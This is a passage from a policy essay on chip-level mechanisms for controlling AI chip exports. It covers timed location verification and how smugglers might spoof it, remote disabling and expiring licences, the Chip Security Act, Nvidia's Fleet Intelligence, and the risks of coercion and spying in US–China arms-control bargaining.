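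An unsigned follow-up proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how this might work in a real data centre. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor would relay the messages, but it could not copy the key or sign anything. The owner would have to let the messages through the firewall. Each landmark would take about 20 measurements and use the fastest, since congestion can only make a chip look further away. The system would flag a chip only if suspicious readings continued over hours or days.

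Satellite positioning would be more precise but less secure. GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and the verifier has to trust that the chip reports them accurately. The signals are also easy to fake. IAPS cites one team that built a working attack for about $200 and another that steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

### Borders and precision

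How fast a chip must reply depends on how close the forbidden territory is. Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the reply arrives within 6 ms. The limit is 1 ms for a landmark in Gdansk, Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Even a chip that really is in Gdansk could miss that limit if its traffic took a short detour or it took a moment to sign its reply.

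More landmarks make the estimate more precise, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. Landmarks can also time signals to one another to measure how delay usually relates to distance in their region. The follow-up proposal cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States with 450. That is precise enough for most countries, but a data centre near a border might need extra landmarks or a secure satellite receiver.

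The basic formula relies on the speed of light. The learned estimates are more precise, but they assume that a chip's traffic behaves like other users' traffic, and a smuggler can try to make it behave differently.

### What the check has to assume

A smuggler can cheat by renting dark fibre, which is spare cable where other traffic won't delay their messages. IAPS puts the rent for a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk at very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Light travels no faster in a rented cable, so the limit of 100 km per millisecond still holds. But if a location estimate allows for ordinary delays, the faster connection can make a chip appear closer than it is.

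Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond through air or space. A cautious checker could therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. This would still place the chip in the Singapore example within 600 km, which rules out Shenzhen. But it would only place the chip in Tokyo within 1,400 km of Osaka, a range that includes parts of China. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought this stricter rule might fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time.

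The landmarks also have to be trustworthy. According to research that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) combines signed messages with statistical methods designed to tolerate a large fraction of dishonest participants. Placing landmarks outside the countries most likely to attack them would also help, though it would make location estimates inside those countries less precise.

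If the chip works out its own position, it must also verify that the landmarks are real. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data centre could set up fake landmark servers in the next room, and the chip would calculate that it was close to the real ones. Signed messages from the landmarks would prevent this.

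Finally, a location check works only if the chip is switched on and connected, and its key stays secret. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot respond, so officials would have to rely on owners to report sales and long shutdowns. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel say that someone with physical access might extract the key, and they propose identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

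### What a location leaves unknown

Export officials may want to check where a chip is, who is using it and what it is being used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats these as separate tasks. A timed signal helps only with the first, and it gives only an approximate location. In the Singapore example, the chip could be in any building within 400 km, including one in Kuala Lumpur.

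It could also be working for almost anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The timing would be the same in both cases. Supporters of location checks see this as a protection for customers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said that the check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with the chip, or even exactly where it is, according to Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

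Location records from many chips can reveal more than a record from one. If thousands of chips responded from the same small area, officials could infer that someone had built a large cluster there. IAPS lists this as a possible use, although it would need location estimates precise to within a few kilometres. Officials would then learn something about a country's computing capacity, but nothing about what the chips were being used for.

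### Cost and value for export controls

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest assessment of whether location checks are worthwhile. It compares five kinds of method: visits by inspectors, chips mailed in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic positioning, which includes timed signals. Only visits and timed signals met all four of the report's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

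The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. A result that holds across so many scenarios is fairly strong evidence that timed signals are the cheaper way to watch a large number of chips, although it still depends on the simulation's assumptions. Someone would still have to visit sites that looked suspicious. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that these visits should come at random or at very short notice, because otherwise an owner can move the chips first.

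CSET calls the cost of timed checks feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS originally expected to need at most several dozen landmarks, costing less than $1 million in total to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, as Transformer notes, the Financial Times found had secretly reached China in three months. But it excludes the cost of investigators, and Mulligan describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, as badly underfunded.

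False alarms could take up much of those investigators' time. Suppose a country imports 100,000 chips and smugglers divert 2% of them. If the checks flag every diverted chip but also 2% of the others, officials receive 2,000 correct alerts and 1,960 false ones. They would have far fewer sites to visit than alerts, because chips in the same building would often fail the checks together.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Court cases and journalists have exposed over ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows how much remains hidden. The total would be twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times what they have found if 90% is hidden.

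CSET concludes that location checks would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also thinks their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Feldgoise said that the extra cost could deter some smugglers, but that the size of this effect was unknowable. CSET's findings therefore support using location checks to aid enforcement, but not relying on a valid reply as proof that a buyer is following the rules.

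The technology seems close to ready. Mulligan reported that Nvidia's documents describe a secret key on the chip. Researchers have already demonstrated timed checks on H100 chips using rented Google servers, according to Transformer. A firmware update, which changes the chip's built-in software, might be enough to add location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

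A working demonstration leaves open who should run the system. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that one organisation track where every chip should be, even after resale, and that a certified third party operate the servers. Chip makers would then not be checking their own customers. But the central record would show where most exported chips were supposed to be, which is far more information than any single landmark would hold.

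### Ways to stop or limit a chip

The simplest form of remote disabling is a direct off command. The chip would contain a public key that lets it recognise a genuine command, and whoever held the matching secret key could tell the chip to stop or slow down. Some consumer products already work similarly. For example, owners can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. For AI chips, this is only a proposal, and Nvidia has said its chips contain no "kill switches", according to Transformer.

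An off command works only if the chip receives it. A smuggler who runs chips in a private data centre can block the command by disconnecting them from the internet, which a law-abiding cloud company cannot easily do because it has to stay online. The command could therefore be most effective against the customers who give the least reason to use it.

Expiring licences avoid this problem because the chip stops working unless the issuer renews its licence. The issuer signs a digital licence for a particular chip, and the chip checks the licence before running. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one version, offline licensing, which RAND examined in 2024. Cutting the internet connection would not help a smuggler, since the chip would still stop when its licence expired.

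The length of the licence determines how quickly the issuer can shut chips down. If licences last 90 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, an issuer that stops renewing them will have shut down a third of the chips after 30 days and all of them after 90. With one-day licences, the whole fleet would stop within a day, but a technical failure at the issuer would also stop every honest customer's chips. The chip also needs a reliable clock, as IAPS notes for a similar design. An owner who could turn the clock back could keep using an old licence.

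A third approach leaves each chip running but limits how many can work together. In the "fixed set" design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, restrictions on the chips' network connections would prevent owners from combining them into large clusters. Suppose only groups of 256 chips could exchange data at full speed. A company with 10,240 chips would have 40 separate groups. It could still serve customers and train small models, but training a very large model would be slow. The limit would be much less effective if developers learned to train large models efficiently over slow connections.

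This limit could be the least threatening of the three to a buyer. If the manufacturer fixed it permanently at the factory, the buyer would know the terms at purchase and nobody could tighten them later. But if a firmware update could change the size of the group, whoever controlled the updates could reduce it to one chip.

Some proposals use geofencing, which combines a location check with remote disabling to disable or slow a chip outside an approved area. Manufacturers already do something similar with printer cartridges, which may not work in a printer from another region. Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that checking a location adds no new way to attack a chip, whereas a shutdown function might let the body that controls it act alone or let an outsider gain access to it.

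Geofencing also makes mistakes much more serious. When an ordinary location check fails, an official can ask the owner what happened, but a geofenced chip might stop while a hospital is using it because the hospital's internet provider had rerouted traffic. The follow-up proposal suggests that chips could slow down or stop after failed checks, but only once thorough tests have shown the system to be accurate and secure.

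The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Ammann helped to design. A secure processor beside the AI chip would monitor the data entering and leaving it and block computations that broke agreed rules. It could stop a training run that had exceeded its permitted size or missed a required safety test, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Several authorised parties would have to approve any change to the rules. The processor could enforce them without reporting the chip's work to outsiders, so a mechanism can protect an owner's secrets very well and still exert great control over how the owner uses the chip.

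### Comparing the powers

The off-chip tools described earlier mostly give their operators information. Power meters measure how much electricity a site uses, so inspectors can estimate how much computing it does. For example, if each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, a site drawing 14 megawatts could be running about 10,000 chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) warns that such rough measurements may reveal only large violations. Network recorders and recomputation can show more about what the chips are computing, but they need access to more sensitive data.

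The table compares typical designs. Details could vary, especially who holds the keys, which the parties to an agreement could share or give to a third party.

| Mechanism and status | What leaves the site | Who receives it | Who holds the keys | Can it stop the chip? | Can the owner remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check (demonstrated) | Signed replies, whose timing shows roughly where the chip is | Operator of the landmarks | The chip holds its own signing key | No | No, but the owner can block the messages, which officials would notice |
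| Direct off command (proposed for AI chips) | Nothing, or a confirmation | Sender of the command | Sender | Yes | No, but disconnecting the chip blocks the command |
| Expiring licence (proposed) | Chip's identity, when the owner asks for renewal | Licence issuer | Licence issuer | Yes, by not renewing | No, unless the maker changes the firmware |
| Limit on cluster size (proposed) | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody if fixed at the factory, otherwise whoever can update it | No, but it can prevent large clusters | No |
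| Power meter (ordinary meters exist, tamper-detecting ones proposed) | Electricity readings | Inspector | Inspector, for signing the readings | No | Yes |
| Network recorder (in pilots) | Ideally a fingerprint of the traffic, at worst a full copy | Inspector or a neutral site | Inspector for signatures, owner for the stored data | No, if it only copies traffic | Yes |
| Recomputation (in pilots) | Ideally only whether the results match, though the checking machines need the code and data | Both sides, through a checker they have agreed on | Owner for the data, both sides for the checker | No | Yes |

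A meter that its owner can unplug is still useful to an inspector, because under an agreement, unplugging it would itself be a sign of cheating.

Locating a chip, knowing what it is doing and being able to stop it are separate powers, and someone can have any one of them without the other two. A landmark operator may know that a chip is in Singapore without knowing whose model it runs. An inspector with a network recorder may learn a lot about the work but have no way to interrupt it. A licence issuer could shut down a data centre without knowing what it does or which country it is in.

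Lawmakers can also keep the powers separate. For example, the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to the text quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, one of its supporters.

Location checks and remote disabling can still share parts. The secret key that identifies a chip in a location check could also tie a licence to that chip, and the landmarks could provide the positions that geofencing needs. Mulligan notes that secure geofencing might require more extensive changes to the chips, so a government might not be able to add it quickly. But a buyer who accepts a location check today has to consider who will control the chip's firmware later, and whether that party could turn the check into a way to disable the chip.

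## Could one country use these mechanisms to coerce others?

Critics of building early worry that the United States could put tracking or disabling functions into exported chips and use them for its own purposes, without any agreement. Their argument has three premises:

1. A handful of American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so one government has legal authority over most of the supply.
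2. That government can order the companies to add a mechanism to their chips, or make it a condition of export, and can then direct how they use it.
3. Without an agreement, no foreign government has a say in what the mechanism is for.

If all this is true, the US government could track or threaten any country that depends on American chips, including its allies. The present government's good intentions would not rule this out, because a future government might not share them.

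The United States has only partial control over the chip supply. TSMC makes most of the chips, in Taiwan, but US export rules cover many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Those rules give the US government no control over a mechanism in a chip that China designs and makes for itself. Whether the US government can direct a mechanism also depends on its design. A power meter cannot switch off a chip, and if several countries shared the keys to a mechanism, none of them could control it alone. An agreement could give other governments a say in what a mechanism is used for, but only if it also settled who holds the keys.

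### Watching a network and cutting countries off

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". They argued that global finance, data and trade tend to pass through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

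Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that banks set up for their own convenience to send payment messages, both to gather intelligence and to cut off a country. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. The United States needed European help to cut Iran off, but it might not need anyone's help to use a mechanism in Nvidia's chips.

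Other countries have chokepoints too. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, China controls roughly 70% of the global supply of rare earth minerals, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics, and it restricted their export in 2025. American manufacturers then faced the kind of pressure that the United States was putting on Chinese chip buyers.

A supplier can also interfere with technology that a customer already uses, though this can be hard to prove. In November 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed that curbs on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments, were hampering his country's drone defences. SpaceX denied throttling the network, Newsroom America reported. The dispute illustrates how a customer that depends on equipment operated by a foreign company may be unable to show why its service got worse, although this case does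 not prove coercion.

### What a mechanism adds to an export ban

The United States can already put pressure on other countries by refusing to sell them chips. Just Security, a law and policy journal, discusses whether to supply countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and lists winning diplomatic concessions as one possible use of American computing resources. Critics of chip mechanisms therefore have to show that the mechanisms would make such coercion worse.

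Remote disabling would let a supplier country coerce its customers, because it works on chips they have already bought. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, evenly spread in age, and each lasts five years. If the supplier stops selling, the country still has 80,000 working chips after one year and 60,000 after two, which gives it time to negotiate or find another supplier. If the same chips ran on the 90-day licences described earlier, the supplier could shut them all down within 90 days by refusing to renew.

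A location check would help the United States enforce an export ban by revealing when a buyer in one country had resold chips to another, though it cannot stop the chips from working. A country that relied on smuggled chips would lose some of its supply, and a country that tolerated smuggling would have more reason to fear losing its own imports. This added power is much smaller than the power to turn off a data centre, and it mostly affects people who are breaking export rules.

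### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* is the main attempt to put location checks into law, and its wording has changed a good deal since U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It would also have required exporters to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

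The original bill went well beyond tracking chips' location. Commerce would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That phrase could cover slowing a smuggled chip down or turning it off. Commerce would also have had to identify mechanisms that would help achieve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. If Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require that mechanism within two years. The bill therefore offered a clear route from tracking smugglers to controlling chips for general foreign policy purposes.

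In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version with longer deadlines. Rehman suspects that the extra time is a result of industry pressure.

| Provision | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires location checks | Within 180 days of the Act becoming law | Within one year |
| Exporters must report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
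| Commerce completes its study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it within two years of the study | It may require it within two years of the study |

Under the committee version, a new mechanism might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed, and might never become compulsory. Commerce could also let exporters meet the location duty through periodic inspections or certifications from companies instead of timed signals. Those alternatives would give Commerce much less continuous information about foreign data centres.

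A later version of the bill also has a clause on kill switches. As quoted by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, the clause prevents anyone from construing the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the quoted text does not ban them. The clause should make it hard for Commerce to order a kill switch under this Act, which gives foreign buyers some reassurance. It would not stop Congress from requiring one in another law, or a company from adding one itself.

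The assurances about data have a similar gap. CAIS Action Fund says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the original bill also allowed Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and to require exporters to supply the information. Rehman, who notes that the committee version keeps this as an option, wants it to be compulsory, partly because the records could help verify a treaty later. The same records would show Washington how much computing power each of its customers had and who was using it, even if there was never a treaty.

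Industry groups opposed the bill for other reasons: they wanted companies to validate the technology at global scale first, and pointed out that many data centres have no internet connection. One association also warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. CAIS Action Fund replies that nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it, and that disconnected sites could use inspections or certifications. This reply answers the practical objections better than the commercial one, because customers may dislike being tracked even if the tracking works.

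Representative Bill Foster's account of Nvidia's private view weakens the technical objection, although Newsroom America reported that the company's representatives never put that view in writing. Foster's plan to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 matters more to the coercion argument, though so far he is only one legislator with a proposal. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Such a law could give whoever issued the licences the power to keep foreign chips from working, which is the fear the kill-switch clause was meant to ease.

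The Chip Security Act is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to that bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

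On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which version of the location duty or the kill-switch clause would survive. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but measures can still be dropped from it at the end. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act.

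Two other measures accompany the location requirement. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Location checks would therefore enter American law as part of an effort to hold China back, even if the same technology could later serve an agreement with China.

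### Fleet Intelligence and the remote-access rule

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also indicate which country the chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

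*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Nvidia was still promoting Fleet Intelligence as a service that let customers see all their chips at once, monitor the chips' health and verify their integrity. Nvidia offered it free and as an open-source project. That same month, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Nvidia's optional location service lacked only a standard requirement to use it.

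Six months later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced such a requirement for some customers. Neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tool's records feed audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia described the wider programme as a way to strengthen oversight of how customers around the world buy, deploy and access its technology.

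Nvidia announced its new rules after a political crisis. Reports in November had revealed a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over the supply of American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned, returned within two weeks, and was due before Congress the day after the announcement. He told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

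Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote-access rule of 16 November the government's first policy response to the scandal. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and asked Congress to give them a firmer basis in law.

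The rule could create demand for more intrusive tools, because it applies to users and a location check cannot show who is renting a chip. Officials enforcing it could identify users from cloud companies' customer records, without any change to the chips, but they may also ask for monitoring software that reveals more.

### Is this function creep?

Fleet Intelligence is a fairly clear case of function creep, the use of a tool for purposes beyond the one it was introduced for. In less than a year, Nvidia turned a tool that helped customers manage their own chips into one that helps a foreign government audit them, and made it compulsory for some customers. The change did not require a new law or a new generation of chips.

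But the change was not secret or very surprising, since Nvidia had confirmed at the start that the tool could indicate location, and Congress was already considering compulsory location checks. The new purpose is to enforce existing export rules, and Nvidia has not announced any function that would let it or the government turn the chips off. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary tracking tool can quickly become compulsory, but weak evidence that tracking leads to remote disabling.

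The Chip Security Act has meanwhile moved in the other direction. Between 2025 and 2026, its deadlines got longer, requiring further mechanisms became optional, and the kill-switch clause was added. Industry lobbying can slow the spread of these powers, but having to rely on it is a problem for foreign customers. Nvidia can protect their interests while those coincide with its own, yet it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for them when it was under pressure in Washington.

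The government does not simply command the company, either. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports indicated that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce eventually restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the scandal broke. If the reports are right, a large supplier can influence how the government uses its powers, but that would not reassure a buyer who has no influence over the government or the supplier.

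CSET recommends an independent operator, which would be an improvement because Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own service. But if that operator were subject to American law, it would protect customers from Nvidia's interests more than from the US government's.

### Tracking as the price of more sales

Supporters of location checks argue that tracking would give other countries more access to chips. If the United States cannot tell where chips go, it must either refuse to sell to countries with a high risk of smuggling or accept that some chips will reach China. CAIS Action Fund thinks location checks would end this dilemma, since officials could approve large sales to a country like Malaysia and still notice if the chips left. The original bill also required Commerce to recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with approved mechanisms.

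Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval. Martin reported that he also worried the new rules could be "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements.

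So far, tracking has come alongside tighter controls. The five countries came under the new licence requirement two weeks before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. It is too soon to tell whether customers who accept tracking will get licences faster, and the scandal might have led to tighter rules anyway. A recommendation to relax controls is not binding, so a fair test would be whether Commerce approves more sales to tracked data centres in these countries over the next year or two.

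Even if sales increase, buyers become more dependent on the supplier. A country with ten times as many American chips has more to lose from a ban. That may be a good bargain if the alternative is having very few chips, and many governments would take it. It would be much worse if the chips also needed a licence to keep running.

### The case for using leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend threatening to throttle trade as a way to get a mutual deal to pace AI development. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States has to be ready to penalize China for refusing. On this view, the coercive power that critics fear could bring about the agreement that verification is meant to support.

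A commentary in Townhall (2026) makes a cruder version of the argument. It says the 2024 US-China talks in Geneva produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it now has some. But the United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so it already had some leverage in Geneva. Asia Society's explanation, that the channel lacked the right institutions and staff, fits the timing better.

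Whether a threat works depends on what China expects to happen if it refuses and if it agrees. Let *N* be the value to China of carrying on without a deal, *D* the value of the deal, and *T* the harm it would suffer if the United States throttled its trade. Let *r* be the chance that the United States carries out the threat if China refuses, and *s* the chance that it throttles China's trade even if China agrees. China gains from agreeing if

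*D* − *s* × *T* > *N* − *r* × *T*

which is the same as

(*r* − *s*) × *T* > *N* − *D*

The left-hand side is the useful leverage. It depends both on how much harm the United States can do and on how much worse it treats China if China refuses than if China agrees.

Suppose carrying on is worth 60 units to China, a deal is worth 50, and throttling would do it 40 units of harm. If China expects a 90% chance of throttling after refusing and 10% after agreeing, the leverage is 0.8 × 40, or 32, which is well above the 10 that China gives up by signing. But if it expects an 80% chance of throttling even after agreeing, the leverage is only 0.1 × 40, or 4, and China refuses. Making throttling more harmful adds little leverage when China expects to be throttled anyway. Even doubling the harm to 80 raises the leverage only to 8, which is still less than 10.

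The United States could also make the deal itself better for China, for example by easing export controls in return for verified limits. If China preferred a deal to carrying on without one, no threat would be necessary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is closer to this view, and argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The two approaches differ mainly on whether China already has enough reason to want a deal.

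### How much leverage there is, and for how long

Rhodium Group expects that in 2027 the computing power installed in the United States will be about six times what Chinese firms can use. It estimates that the ratio would rise to about 12 if Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200 chips for China.

By 2030, the ratio would depend mostly on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Rhodium Group puts it at 17 if growth is slow and 5 if it is fast. American leverage could therefore be largest within the next year or two and shrink afterwards. Using that leverage might make it shrink faster, since buyers who fear losing their supply have more reason to buy Chinese chips. Huang and others have long made this argument against export controls. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that China was trying to build its own AI supply chain long before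 the American restrictions, so lifting them would probably not end that effort.

China can also retaliate, most obviously through its control of rare earths. Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation is one reason the United States may never fully commit to strict controls. This lowers *r* in the formula, because Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threat.

The greater weakness is how the United States has used its leverage so far. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticised the arrangement for muddling national security with trade aims. When the administration later agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, it appeared to get nothing from China in return, according to the Carnegie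 Endowment. Beijing could reasonably conclude that access to chips depends more on American revenue and domestic politics than on anything China does about AI.

A ban written into law could have the same defect. If the final text of the AI Overwatch Act stops sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and doesn't let the president lift the ban as part of a deal, the ban will give China no reason to sign an agreement during those months. Congress could turn the ban into leverage by stating which verified limits would end it.

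### Helping an agreement or replacing one

If the United States can slow China on its own, it may also lose interest in an agreement. Rhodium Group describes the reasoning of Anthropic and others who want tighter controls as being that advanced AI may be dangerous enough to require limits on the pace of development, but that the United States can accept slowing its own companies only if China slows down too. Export controls could slow China without its consent. The United States could then choose its own pace without allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres.

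Such a policy might still reduce the danger, because slowing down with a secure lead is safer than racing. It also would not require a way to inspect Chinese data centres. But the slowdown would last only as long as the lead, and it would not assure China that American companies had slowed down. If Chinese production grew quickly, the United States could have much less leverage in 2030 and still no agreement.

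The November events fit either account. Rhodium Group says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the remote-access rule, which Commerce issued days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The tighter controls did not stop the summit, which produced the understanding on military AI. But none of the announced results of the US-China dialogue links easing chip controls to limits on AI development. Without such an offer, the controls look more like a substitute for an agreement than a means of getting one.

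Salib's proposal also supports remote disabling less than it may seem to, because the United States can already restrict trade through export licences. Location checks would make the threat of restrictions somewhat stronger by making smuggling harder. Inspection tools such as power meters and network recorders could let Washington check whether China was keeping its side of a deal, which would give it grounds to ease the pressure.

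Remote disabling would increase *T* more than any of these, but it could also raise *s*. An American promise to leave Chinese data centres alone would give China little assurance if Washington could break it overnight, and every American chip that China installed under the deal would add to what Washington could switch off.

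## Could they be used for spying or create new security holes?

These tools could do harm even if no government used them to coerce anyone. A government could use inspections of a rival's data centres as cover for spying, or use data from chips at home to watch its own companies and citizens. Outsiders could also break into a reporting or disabling system that was built for good reasons. A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent the other two.

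### Enough to reassure, but too much to be safe

Rivals spend enormous sums on weapons, although agreed limits could leave both sides richer and no less safe. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections are an obstacle to agreement because they can reveal more than whether a country is cheating. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but the paper finds this incomplete because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

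An agreement needs to allow enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by using what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Their model shows what determines the minimum. If we ignore the discount for time, a country keeps its promise when

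[*a* + *t* × (1 − *a*)] × *B* ≥ *a* × *G* − *k*

Here *a* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitoring catches it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *B* is the benefit of the deal, which the country loses once the other side discovers the programme, either through monitoring or because it succeeds. *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

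Suppose *B* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding, monitoring needs at least a 44% chance of catching it. If the chance of success rises to 15%, that minimum rises to 76%. Better algorithms could raise the minimum for AI agreements in the same way, since they would let a cheat train a forbidden model faster or with fewer chips.

How much inspection a state will accept depends on what other secrets the inspectors might see. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily count huge ships that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, which Britain resisted. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Private records like these are good evidence that officials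 feared inspections, but weaker evidence that this fear decided the outcome, since the governments also disagreed about much else.

### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

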